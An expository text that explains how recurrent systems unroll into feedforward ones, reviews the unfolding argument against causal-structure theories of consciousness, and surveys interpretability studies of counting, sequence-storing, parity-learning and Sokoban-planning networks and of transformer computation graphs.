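So far, an unrolled graph has described a device that runs in time, but we can also use it as a building plan. The parity register has one XOR gate and one memory cell. Suppose we instead connect four XOR gates in a row, each with its own input wire and each passing its result to the next. The row has the same graph and equations as the register unrolled for four steps, but p(2) is now the value on the wire after gate 2, whereas in the register it is what the cell holds after step 2.

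People use "unrolling" for both the description and the device. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte say we unroll a recurrent network in time when we draw its steps one after another. We unroll it in space when we turn that drawing into a larger feedforward network, where signals never return to a part they have already passed through. Many connections in this larger network are exact copies of each other.

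### What the shared graph leaves out

This table gives p(1) to p(4) for the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1.

| | Register | Row of four gates |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| p(2) set to 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| A gate breaks and computes OR (in the row, gate 3) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| A fifth input, 1, arrives | p(5) = 0 | no gate to receive it |

Setting the register's cell at one step has the same effect as setting the corresponding wire in the row, so interventions on the state match one to one. Each device is a causal abstraction of the other, and interchange interventions would always give the same results on both.

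Damage affects the two devices differently because the register uses its only gate at every step, while the row has a separate gate for each step. If the register's gate starts to compute OR, it does so throughout the run, but a broken gate in the row computes incorrectly at only one step. The row behaves like the damaged register only if all four of its gates fail in the same way, and the register behaves like the damaged row only if its gate fails for one step and then recovers.

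The row also has a fixed maximum length, and it has no memory. The register can wait an hour after the fourth input and then continue from its stored parity. In the row, the value on each wire depends only on the inputs present now.

If we test what a device implements only by intervening on states in the unrolled graph, we can't tell the register from the row. To tell them apart, the model also has to record which mechanisms belong to the same part, for example with one rule variable for all the register's steps and a separate one for each gate in the row. Chalmers's automata distinguish the devices because they tie each component of the state to a fixed physical region, and no single region of the row goes through the register's sequence of values.

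Any recurrent network that runs for a limited time has a feedforward equivalent, but van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that the equivalent may be too large to build or to fit in an animal's head. If each step of a brain's activity lasted a millisecond, unrolling one hour of it would take 3.6 million copies of the brain. A feedforward network also does the same amount of computation for every input. In *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, a recurrent network classified images and stopped when its confidence reached a threshold. When the threshold was set so that the network used as much computation on average as a given feedforward network, the two were about equally accurate. With more time, the recurrent network was more accurate than any of the feedforward networks.

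We can't always fold a feedforward network into a recurrent one, because this requires a function that is useful to apply repeatedly. But residual networks, which are very deep feedforward networks for recognising images, become equivalent to recurrent ones if we force certain layers to share weights. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe experiments by Liao and Poggio in which networks constrained this way performed about as well as ordinary residual networks.

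### The unfolding argument

Some theories of consciousness imply that the difference between the register and the row matters a great deal. According to neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, the first sweep of signals through the brain's visual areas is unconscious, and experience begins when higher areas send signals back to lower ones. Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) uses a number, φ (phi), to measure how much of a system's causal power depends on its parts acting together. A system without feedback has a φ of zero and, according to IIT, no experience.

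Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, call these causal structure theories and argue that they are either false or outside science. They use four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field depend on people's reports of their experiences.
2. For every recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
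3. If two systems have the same input-output function, no physical measurement can distinguish them unless it looks inside them.
4. We can't assume beforehand that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because we are trying to find out how the brain produces it.

Suppose a feedforward copy of a person answers every question the way the person does. If supporters of a causal structure theory accept that the copy may be conscious, their theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment can show that they are right.

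Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the recurrent, sound-processing part of a patient's brain with a feedforward implant. The implant produces the same outputs from the same inputs, so the rest of the brain works as before, and the patient still says that the rain sounds like music.

They also show how to raise φ without changing behaviour. They split a feedforward network into two stages, so that it computes F(x) = f₂(f₁(x)). Between the stages they insert a recurrent device with high φ that applies a reversible function g, followed by a feedforward network that undoes g. The whole network computes f₂(g⁻¹(g(f₁(x)))), which is still F(x), but it has the φ of the inserted device. In IIT, a system's structure also determines which experience it has. In one of their examples, the inserted device has the structure for the smell of ham, so according to IIT the network smells ham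 while it reports seeing a cat.

A feedforward copy of this kind needn't resemble the row of gates. Doerig and colleagues rely on theorems that recurrent and feedforward networks can both approximate any input-output function as closely as we like, so the copy may share no intermediate state with the original. Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, see the same difficulty for IIT: the process that IIT holds responsible for consciousness need not accompany any particular behaviour, so we can't test the theory's predictions directly.

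### Does a feedforward copy always exist?

The premise that every recurrent system has a feedforward equivalent holds only up to a maximum running time, as the row of four gates shows. A human life is finite, so a feedforward equivalent of a brain is possible in principle. Unrolling 80 years in steps of a millisecond would take about 2.5 trillion copies of the brain. Doerig and colleagues agree that a feedforward brain is impractical, and suggest that this is why brains are recurrent and why φ may track human consciousness without explaining it. Their argument requires only that a feedforward equivalent be possible, and an equivalent of a small brain region or a small robot would be enough.

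Brains also change their connections as they learn. A feedforward network with fixed weights that receives only the current stimulus can't match such a system, because the same stimulus should get a different response after learning. But the changing weights are part of the state, as in the earlier discussion of mechanism changes. A copy that receives the whole history of inputs and passes the current weights from layer to layer can therefore match the original for any fixed length of time, though it has to be larger.

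Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, also reject this premise, but their case doesn't depend on rejecting it. The argument can be made with a robot that runs a simulation of a real brain on an ordinary computer, instead of with a feedforward network. They compare this robot to the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment in which the people of China simulate a brain by telephoning each other, each playing one neuron. Block wanted to show that something can have the right functional organisation and still lack experience. Usher and colleagues write that it would be surprising if almost the same example proved the opposite.

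### Reports, and looking inside

The third premise makes a large exception for measurements inside a system. Doerig and colleagues count a brain under electrical stimulation as another input-output function, with the electrode as an extra input. The copy can match any electrode that its builder planned for. For example, if an electrode turns the register's gate into an OR gate, the builder of the row can match this by running one extra wire to all four gates. But someone can always break a single gate that the builder didn't plan for, which reveals the difference. Experiments can therefore distinguish the two kinds of system, and the dispute is over whether we can learn anything about consciousness from such experiments.

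Naotsugu Tsuchiya, a co-author of the 2023 paper, had already replied to the argument with other co-authors in 2019. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post about an early published defence of IIT, describes the defenders as accepting claims like the third premise with the added words "except for consciousness". It also describes them as thinking it fair to use what we know about a person's insides when comparing the person with a black box.

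In 2023, Usher and colleagues argued that reports are not the only evidence of consciousness. If we show a clear picture to someone who is awake and paying attention, we can infer without asking that they see it, because we know we would see it in their place. Usher and colleagues accept a report as good evidence if the speaker isn't hiding anything, the pathways from experience to speech work, and the speaker resembles us in relevant ways, such as brain structure. A feedforward robot fails the last condition, and the cerebellum, the part of our brain that most resembles it, has no particular role in consciousness.

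Earlier critics of the unfolding argument had also appealed to first-person experience. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answered them in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, arguing that accepting IIT would mean rejecting its axioms. The axioms rest on what people say about their experience. But if experience can come and go without affecting anything we can measure, then it has no effects, and we can't trust what people say about it.

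Experience could cause a person's reports even if something else causes the reports of a feedforward copy. In the same way, the memory cell causes the register's answers, although the row gives the same answers without one. The network that smells ham is a harder case for IIT, because its report stays the same whichever experience we insert.

Usher and colleagues also reject the premise that brain activity can't serve as evidence. They propose using magnetic pulses to disrupt the recurrent signals in one brain area, in ourselves or in volunteers, and checking whether the experience changes. The test isn't circular, because we can interpret the result without assuming any theory. However, disrupting the signals also disrupts whatever function they perform, so a functionalist would expect the experience to change too. To separate the two explanations, we would have to replace the recurrent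 circuit with a feedforward one that does the same job, as in the implant case, and the patient would report no difference whichever side was right. Usher and colleagues foresee this objection and answer that they are testing whether human consciousness needs recurrence, not whether consciousness in other systems does.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, prove a more general result, of which they consider the unfolding argument a small special case. To test a theory, we compare the experience that it predicts from data about the inside of a system with the experience that we infer from the system's reports. The proof goes as follows:

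1. Suppose the theory is at least minimally informative. For any internal data, there are then other internal data from which it predicts an incompatible experience.
2. Suppose the internal data and the reports are independent, so that we can change the inside of a system and keep its reports the same.
3. For any report, there are then two possible systems that both give it, and the theory predicts incompatible experiences for them.
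4. We infer the same experience from both, because the reports are the same, so the prediction and the inference disagree for at least one of them.

Either all our inferences from reports are wrong, or the theory is already false. Replacing a recurrent network with a feedforward one is one such substitution, but we could also replace a brain with a Turing machine, or a deep network with one that has a single hidden layer. The result therefore applies to most current theories of consciousness, including global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. A theory avoids this result if it predicts experience from the reports themselves, but then its predictions can never disagree with our inferences, and no experiment could refute it. Kleiner and Hoel attribute the problem to how researchers test theories of consciousness,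 not to IIT in particular.

The proof depends on which systems count as possible. Kleiner and Hoel include every system that could in principle take part in the experiment. In the people we can study, however, what is inside the brain and what the person reports are not independent, since an injury to the visual areas changes what a patient reports seeing. A theory that covers only human brains is therefore much less vulnerable to the proof than one that covers every system.

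Usher and colleagues use the same reasoning against functionalism, which holds that consciousness depends on what a system's states do, not on what it consists of. Different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, just as different wiring can. We can add any number to an input, subtract it again and then run the original algorithm, which gives infinitely many algorithms with the same results. Block describes a robot that behaves like a person by looking up each response in an enormous table. If we exclude theories about wiring because behaviour can't confirm them, we should also exclude theories about algorithms, which would leave little except behaviourism.

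Herzog and colleagues say that if we define a global workspace by its function, the lookup table has one too (a reply to a similar argument by Kleiner, quoted by Usher and colleagues). This is hard to accept if "function" means an algorithm. A table with the 16 answers for four-bit parity gives the same results as the row of gates, but only the row has a value for the parity of the first two inputs, which we can change to flip the answer. So interventions can show that the two devices run different algorithms, but only if we look inside. Functionalists who accept this evidence about algorithms can't reject similar evidence about wiring merely because it comes from inside. They can still object that knowing a system's wiring doesn't tell us which wiring produces experience, but knowing its algorithm doesn't tell us which algorithms produce experience either.

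### Recurrence in the wiring and in the algorithm

IIT is stricter than any definition of implementation discussed so far. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025), two systems can go through matching sequences of whole-system states and still integrate different amounts of information. Two small counters show how this can happen. Each has two bits, a and b, and returns to its starting state after four steps.

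| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary counter (a, b) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ring counter (a, b) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the binary counter, b flips at every step and a becomes a XOR b. Bit b affects a, but a never affects b, so the pair has a φ of zero. In the ring counter, a copies b and b becomes the opposite of a. Each bit affects the other, and the pair has a φ above zero.

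If we keep a and replace b with a XOR b, every state of the binary counter becomes the matching state of the ring counter. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow invertible recodings in their definition of implementation, so if this one is in the permitted class, each counter implements the other. IIT doesn't allow this recoding, because the theory is about how a system's physical units affect one another. Albantakis describes this as a difference between what a system is causally and what it does.

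For the same reason, a loop in software doesn't count as a loop in the machine under IIT. Albantakis describes a toy model of a standard computer that simulates a small integrated system. The computer's causal structure is fundamentally different from that of the system it simulates, so under IIT, running a recurrent program doesn't give the computer the experience that the original system would have.

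Computational functionalists hold that the right computation is enough for consciousness, but they can disagree about whether that computation has to be recurrent. We can call an algorithm recurrent if it repeatedly applies the same operation to its own results. The row of XOR gates does this although no signal ever returns to a gate. In a 2023 report that looked for signs of consciousness in AI systems, Butlin and co-authors count recurrent processing theory as compatible with computational functionalism only if "recurrent" describes the algorithm. If it describes the wiring, the theory conflicts with computational functionalism, as IIT does.

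Doerig and colleagues go further and say that a system without recurrence can perform the function a theory describes. They sketch a feedforward global workspace in which each layer copies the contents of the previous layer and other processes can read any layer, so the contents remain available as if in memory. They add that if supporters of global workspace theory insisted on recurrence for its own sake, the unfolding argument would apply to them too.

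| Position | What has to be recurrent | Unrolled copy of a conscious brain | Feedforward lookup table with the same behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIT | the wiring | not conscious | not conscious |
| Recurrent processing theory, about wiring | the wiring | not conscious | not conscious |
| Recurrent processing theory, about algorithms | the algorithm | can be conscious | not conscious |
| Global workspace theory, as Herzog and colleagues read it | nothing | can be conscious | can be conscious |
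| Usher and colleagues | perhaps the wiring, in humans | open | open |

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts such disagreements by the level of description on which consciousness depends. It distinguishes five levels: a system's behaviour, its computations, its intrinsic causal structure, the whole organism, and the organism together with its environment. If consciousness depends on one of these levels, two systems that are the same at that level have the same experience, even if they differ at other levels.

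For sequences of four inputs, the lookup table matches the parity register only in behaviour. The row of gates also matches the register's computation, if we count the running parities as part of that computation, but it has a different causal structure. Chandaria and colleagues therefore put IIT at a separate level from theories about computation.

They also built a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with the weight a user gives each level. For current language models, it produced probabilities of a capacity for consciousness from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they set the weights and interpreted the evidence. They warn that this range shows how much the assumptions matter and is not an estimate. The choice of level affected the results as much as the interpretation of the evidence did.

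## Testing what a recurrent network implements

A recurrent network has a loop built into it. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, writes its update as

h(t+1) = g(h(t), x(t))

where x(t) is the input token and h(t), the hidden state, is a list of numbers. A second function turns each new hidden state into a prediction of the next token. In the unrolled causal model, every copy of the hidden state has the same mechanism g.

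This model is exact, but it doesn't show which algorithm the network has learned. A network that counts tokens may not store the count in any single neuron. To test a claim about the algorithm, we have to find the part of the hidden state that plays the role of each of the algorithm's variables.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search finds variables that a network spreads over many neurons. Suppose that we think a network keeps a count.

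1. We apply a rotation Q to the hidden state, which gives z = Qh. A few components of z are meant to hold the count, and the others hold everything else.
2. We stop two runs, the base and the source, at some step. We replace the count components of the base's z with those of the source's, rotate back, and let the base run continue from the new hidden state.
3. We make the same swap in the algorithm, which gives the output that the network should now produce.
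4. We adjust Q by gradient descent until the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. We measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of runs.

The new hidden state is Q⁻¹((1 − D)Qh_base + DQh_source), where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each count component and a 0 for every other component.

A network with two neurons might store a count c and a phase p (0 or 1) as h = (0.6c − 0.8p, 0.8c + 0.6p). A base with c = 5 and p = 0 has the state (3, 4), and a source with c = 10 and p = 1 has the state (5.2, 8.6). Replacing the base's first neuron with the source's gives (5.2, 4), which corresponds to a count of 6.32 and a phase of −1.76. Rotating the states to separate c from p, swapping only the count, and rotating back gives (6, 8), which corresponds to a count of 10 and a phase of 0.

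Sutter and colleagues describe how researchers usually treat a map with low error as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm. For a claim about a loop, the map must meet further requirements.

### One alignment for every step

Let G be the update rule of the algorithm's loop. To show that a network implements the loop, we need a single map π from hidden states to the algorithm's states, such that

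π(g(h, x)) = G(π(h), x)

for every input x and every hidden state h that a run or an interchange intervention can produce. If we allow a different map πₜ at each step, the condition becomes πₜ₊₁(g(h, x)) = G(πₜ(h), x), which is much easier to satisfy.

Suppose that we replace the XOR gate in the parity register with an XNOR gate, and call the stored bit q.

| Step t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
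| Input x(t) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| p(t), XOR register | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| q(t), XNOR register | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At even steps q equals p, and at odd steps it is the opposite of p, so the XNOR register matches the XOR register at every step if we read q directly at even steps and invert it at odd steps. Every swap between two runs at the same step also has the predicted effect. But the device tracks whether the number of 0s is odd and has no record of which steps are even, so we supplied that information when we chose the maps.

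Copying a value from one step into a different step of another run reveals the problem. At step 2, q = 1 means that the number of 1s is odd, but at step 3 the same value means that the number is even. Separate alignments for each step therefore show only that we can match the network to the unrolled graph.

A single map can also satisfy the condition by accident on short runs. A device that stores its last four inputs satisfies it for up to four steps if π is the parity of the four cells. At the fifth step the oldest input drops out, and the answer is wrong whenever that input was 1. So we have to test π on longer runs than those we used to find it, without refitting it. If the network's ordinary output is also wrong on these runs, the network implements the loop only up to some length.

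### Matching a number of tokens

Grant and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to networks that had learned to match numbers. Their task follows a test that psychologists gave to people whose language has no exact number words. The network receives between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens and then a trigger token. It must produce as many response tokens as there were demonstration tokens, then an end-of-sequence token.

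The task has three versions. In the Multi-Object version, the demonstration tokens are a random mixture of three kinds, and the response token is different from all of them. The Single-Object version has one kind of demonstration token and a different response token. The Same-Object version uses one token for both demonstration and response.

The recurrent networks were LSTMs and GRUs, which are similar but carry a single state vector from step to step. Grant and colleagues trained five of each on each version, without sequences of 4, 9, 14 or 17 objects, and analysed only networks that were more than 99 per cent accurate. They compared two programs:

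- Up-Down has one counter, which goes up with each demonstration and down with each response. A phase variable records whether the trigger has appeared. The program stops when the counter returns to 0.
- Up-Up has one counter for demonstrations and another for responses, as well as a phase variable. It stops when the two counters are equal.

Suppose the base run has had three demonstrations and one response, and the source run two demonstrations and one response. The Up-Down counter is 2 in the base and 1 in the source. After we replace the base's counter with the source's, the network should produce one more response instead of two.

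Grant and colleagues chose the base and source steps independently and trained one map for each variable over all the sampled steps. Their test therefore includes the first part of the criterion, because the count has to lie in the same directions early and late in a sequence, whether the network is counting up or down.

Each cell of the table gives the interchange intervention accuracies, in per cent, for the program's two variables. These are count and phase for Up-Down, and the demonstration and response counts for Up-Up.

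| Network | Map | Program | Multi-Object | Single-Object | Same-Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | rotation | Up-Down | 94.6, 93.7 | 90.8, 88.9 | 37.0, 37.3 |
| GRU | rotation | Up-Up | 48.1, 41.7 | 60.6, 47.7 | 25.0, 40.2 |
| GRU | linear | Up-Down | 99.1, 98.8 | 99.5, 99.1 | 99.1, 99.2 |
| GRU | linear | Up-Up | 91.7, 92.2 | 98.4, 98.9 | 97.4, 98.1 |
| LSTM | rotation | Up-Down | 99.3, 99.1 | 98.9, 99.1 | 95.8, 95.0 |
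| LSTM | rotation | Up-Up | 54.2, 53.7 | 40.9, 43.9 | 86.0, 80.1 |
| LSTM | linear | Up-Down | 99.3, 99.1 | 99.2, 99.0 | 99.2, 99.1 |
| LSTM | linear | Up-Up | 98.5, 98.6 | 99.0, 99.1 | 98.5, 97.0 |

With rotations, Up-Down fits the networks much better than Up-Up when the response token is distinct. These networks have learned a single counter that they use in both phases, although they were given no symbols for numbers.

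The rotation matters. In an LSTM with 20 components, the activity of two neurons closely followed the count, but swapping both gave an accuracy of only 39.9 per cent.

The counter is not perfectly discrete. In GRUs, swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. People's errors in comparing numbers follow a similar pattern. Grant and colleagues point out that the training data contain more small counts than large ones, which may explain part of the pattern in GRUs.

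The experiments didn't test the second part of the criterion. The sequences used to train and test the maps had at most 20 objects, so the results support only a loop that counts to 20. We could show the same networks 30 objects and reuse the existing maps, but the errors at large counts are a reason to expect poor results.

### When a rotation fails

The GRUs trained on the Same-Object task solve it, but no rotation aligns them well with either program. Grant and colleagues looked at the two directions in which one such network's hidden state varied most. During the demonstrations, the state moved along a line. At the trigger, it jumped back to the start of a parallel line and moved along it in the same direction, at a speed that depended on the number of objects.

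This suggested a third program. It moves along a fixed interval, and after the trigger it sets its step size so that it reaches the end after the right number of responses. With a rotation, this program scored only 58.1 per cent.

Replacing the rotation with a more flexible linear map raised accuracy for the Up-Down count from 37 to 99 per cent. The map is z = X(h + b), where X is an invertible symmetric matrix and b is a constant vector.

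A rotation keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular, so it can't separate variables that a network stores along non-perpendicular directions. Suppose that h = c·(1, 0) + p·(0.6, 0.8). With the same counts and phases as before, the base is (5, 0) and the source is (10.6, 0.8). Swapping the component along (1, 0) gives (10.6, 0), a count of 10.6 instead of 10, because the swap also carries over 0.6 from the source's phase. No rotation avoids this, but a linear map can read the count as h₁ − 0.75h₂, which is exactly 10 for the source.

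The greater flexibility has a drawback, because linear maps also give accuracies above 90 per cent for Up-Up. Grant and colleagues suggest that this is possible because the Up-Down counter is the difference between the two Up-Up counters. But this explains only how to get one counter from two. The single counter is 0 after five demonstrations and five responses, and also after two of each, but the map has to distinguish these cases to transfer the demonstration count. An invertible map can't create this information, so the hidden state must still contain the number of demonstrations during the response phase.

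The network may not use that information in its ordinary runs. A linear map can read a number from one part of the state and write it into another part that controls the output, as in the first section's thought experiment about verb number. High accuracy with a linear map shows that we can steer the network with a program's variables, but it is weak evidence about which program the network runs. Linear maps don't fit every program, however. For the program with variable step sizes, they reached 72.2 per cent accuracy on Multi-Object GRUs and 89.4 per cent on Same-Object GRUs.

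### Transformers on the same task

The swaps described earlier showed that small two-layer transformers recompute the count from the tokens at every step, so Grant and colleagues tested a third kind of program for them. It assigns +1 to each demonstration token and −1 to each response token, adds up these values over the whole sequence at every step, and stops when the total is 0.

One experiment aligned the value of a single token with that token's embedding, the vector that represents it on input. In transformers with rotary position encodings, which tell the network how far apart tokens are, accuracy was 80 per cent. It rose to 93.5 per cent when the training sequences also contained filler tokens, which prevent the network from working out the count from positions. Aligning the Up-Down count with the first layer's output gave an accuracy of only 11 to 13 per cent.

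They also trained a one-layer transformer without position encodings on a simplified task. Its attention computes a weighted average over the earlier tokens. Adding or removing one token's contribution to this average changed where the network stopped, with 100 per cent accuracy.

Grant and colleagues prove that a transformer needs at least t layers to hold the state of a step-by-step process at position t, because each layer can pass the state forward by only one position. The proof assumes that each position computes its state from the previous position's state. A count doesn't require this, since one layer can add up all the tokens at once. The theorem therefore rules out a loop that runs along the sequence in a two-layer transformer, but it doesn't rule out that some position contains the count. The swaps are better evidence that the later positions don't rely on such a count.

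### Storing a sequence by magnitude

Rotations and linear maps can find a variable only if the network stores it along particular directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found networks that store variables differently. They trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and tested three ways the hidden state at the end of the input could store the tokens.

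| Hidden state size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A set of directions for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A set of directions for each pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| A magnitude for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The numbers are the percentages of interventions that had the predicted effect. The smallest networks use the same directions for every position and add each later token at a smaller scale, much as the digits of 352 stand for 300, 50 and 2. When the network starts to repeat the sequence, the first token is the largest in the hidden state, so the network outputs it. The network then receives this token as its next input and subtracts it from the state, which leaves the second token as the largest.

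Csordás and colleagues replaced a token by adding the difference between the learned vectors for the new and old tokens, scaled for the position. With the scaling largely disabled, accuracy in the networks of size 64 fell to 21 per cent.

The network repeats the sequence with a loop that outputs the token with the largest magnitude and then removes it. Csordás and colleagues intervened only on the state before this loop began, so they didn't test whether one map works at every step. They also note that a magnitude code suits a network that recalls a sequence in order, but not one that has to look up an arbitrary item, and that numerical precision limits how long the sequence can be.

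Since then, researchers have widened the class of permitted maps. Grant and colleagues' linear maps are one example, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines distributed alignment search with any learnable invertible map. But with no limit on the map, Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies, and almost any algorithm fits the network. The magnitude code avoids this problem because it is a specific hypothesis with a few scaling parameters, so an experiment can refute it. The same intervention was much less accurate on small networks that Csordás and colleagues had trained to produce the sequence without seeing their own previous outputs.

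### A network that learns a loop

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed a recurrent network as it learned parity. The network had 100 units, and they trained it on every sequence of up to ten bits. At each stage of training, they treated the hidden vector after each sequence as a state, and counted two sequences as reaching the same state if they gave the same vector. The states and the transitions between them form an automaton.

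The network first learned a tree, with a separate state for each sequence. A full tree for sequences of up to ten bits has 2,047 states. It gives the right parity for these sequences only because each state has its own entry, and it has no entries for sequences of eleven bits. As the training error reached zero, states began to merge until only a finite number remained. After that, the network was correct on every length tested, up to 10,000 bits.

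Training rewarded the network only for short sequences, so it isn't obvious why states should merge. Van Rossem and Saxe explain it by continuity. Suppose that two nearby states should lead to the same output and one of them already does. Moving the other state closer then also improves its output, so gradient descent can push the two together. In their simplified model, two states merge only if

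- they require the same output after every continuation in the data, and
- C < N·Gⁿ⁻ᵐ.

Here N is the number of continuations, n is the length of the shortest one, m is the length of the shorter of the two sequences that led to the states, and C is a constant that depends on the network. G is the factor by which one step shrinks distances between states at the start of training. Because G is below 1, the right side grows with m, so states reached by longer sequences merge first. More data and smaller starting weights also help states merge. In the experiments, 103,460 pairs merged, and in every pair the two states produced the same later outputs.

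States for short sequences may stay separate, so the final automaton can have more than the two states that parity needs. The map π then sends several network states to the same parity. This still meets both parts of the criterion, since one map covers every step and the network works at a thousand times the training length. Van Rossem and Saxe didn't swap hidden states between runs, but swapping merged states should change nothing, because both sequences lead to the same vector.

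### Planning between moves

Some recurrent agents repeat a computation before each action. In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid and can't pull them, so a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent that runs three ticks, or applications of the same three-layer update, before each move. The agent had no built-in model of the game or planning method.

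Bush and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict, from the hidden state, the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Together, these predictions form a plan. When they made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the plans became more accurate as the number of ticks increased.

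To change the agent's plans, they then used levels designed with a short and a long route. They added the classifier's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step, and a direction vector to the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. Depending on the layer, the agent walked the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of trials and pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent. With random vectors of similar size, the averages were 28 to 34 per cent and 4 to 32 per cent respectively. These interventions show that the agent acts on the plan, but they last for many steps, so they don't isolate what a single tick does.

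Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the ticks themselves in a similar network trained on 10 × 10 boards. The hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid with one value per board square. In 59 of them, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will move in a certain direction from there. Erasing these channels' stored values reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3 per cent of cases.

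The plan grows because the weights between these channels copy a high value to the next square along the path. The network extends paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along the path and erase it, so another route can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues blocked this erasure by making the negative values positive. The path then survived in 85.1 per cent of cases in the channels for distant moves and 48.9 per cent in the channels for near moves.

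They also set the starting hidden state to contain two unfinished paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When both paths lacked two squares, the network chose the longer one. When the longer path lacked three squares and the shorter path lacked two, it chose the shorter one. So the network prefers short routes only because they usually take fewer ticks to complete.

This network meets the first part of the criterion fairly well, because the same channels represent the plan throughout and the same weights extend it at every tick. It meets the second part only partly, because it solves zig-zag levels larger than any in its training, up to 15 × 15 squares, but fails on all levels above that size. It fails on these because the values in the channels fade as the path grows.

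Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. This is a mechanism change because it affects every tick. The network then solved zig-zag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares and another level at 40 × 40, where it had previously failed at 30 × 30. On much larger levels the values faded again, and with larger factors the plan could get stuck on a wrong path while activity elsewhere became chaotic.

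## Transformers that generate text token by token

The recurrent networks of the previous section carry information forward in a hidden state of fixed size, which a transformer doesn't have. In one forward pass, a transformer computes a vector for every token in the text, layer by layer, and it runs a new pass to generate each token. A step can therefore repeat from one layer to the next or from one token to the next, and an unrolled graph has to show both kinds of repetition.

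### The graph of one forward pass

Let h(t, l) be the vector at position t after layer l. At layer 0 it depends only on the token x(t). At later layers,

h(t, l) = Fₗ(h(1, l−1), …, h(t, l−1)).

The function Fₗ has two parts. Attention takes a weighted average of the vectors at positions 1 to t, using weights it computes from those vectors. A small feedforward network, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, another function turns the vector at position t into a probability for every possible token at position t+1.

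The graph is a grid, with positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Every arrow goes up one layer, either straight up or diagonally to the right, so there are no loops. With four tokens and three layers, the grid has 16 vectors and 30 arrows. No path has more than three arrows, however long the text is. If each layer carries out one step of an algorithm, a single pass can carry out only three steps in a row.

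Each layer has its own Fₗ, which it applies at every position. Changing the weights of layer 2 is therefore a mechanism change that affects every position, even though no vector goes through layer 2 twice in a single forward pass.

### The graph of generation

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, describe a text generator as three fixed parts. The transformer reads at most N tokens, its context window, and returns a probability for each possible next token. A decoding rule selects the next token. A context manager selects the tokens for the transformer's next pass. In the simplest case, it appends the chosen token to the text, and generation stops when the decoding rule selects an end-of-sequence token.

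To show token-by-token generation in the causal graph, we add an arrow from the top vector at position t to the token x(t+1), which is the parent of h(t+1, 0). If decoding always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines every later token. Random sampling adds an outside input to each choice.

Only the new arrow leads from the top of the grid back to the bottom. In a three-layer transformer, h(4, 2) can influence h(5, 3) directly, but it can influence h(5, 1) only by changing the token x(5). Each generated token adds another pass through the three layers, so 100 tokens allow 300 layer steps in a row. Between consecutive passes, this path goes through a single token, which carries less than 16 bits if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens.

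The designer fixes the number of layers before training, and every text uses the same number. The number of tokens depends on the data because the end-of-sequence token can come at any step, but the context window limits how many tokens one forward pass can use.

### A state that grows

For a transformer, the sequence of tokens so far is a state that grows by one token per step, as in the small number-matching transformers described earlier.

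No arrow in the grid points left, so a new token never changes the earlier vectors. A system can therefore store a key vector and a value vector for each position and layer, and compute only one new column per token instead of recomputing the whole grid. Attention compares the new position with each stored key to get weights, then uses them to average the stored values. Together with the latest token, the stored keys and values are also a state, and they grow by one column per step.

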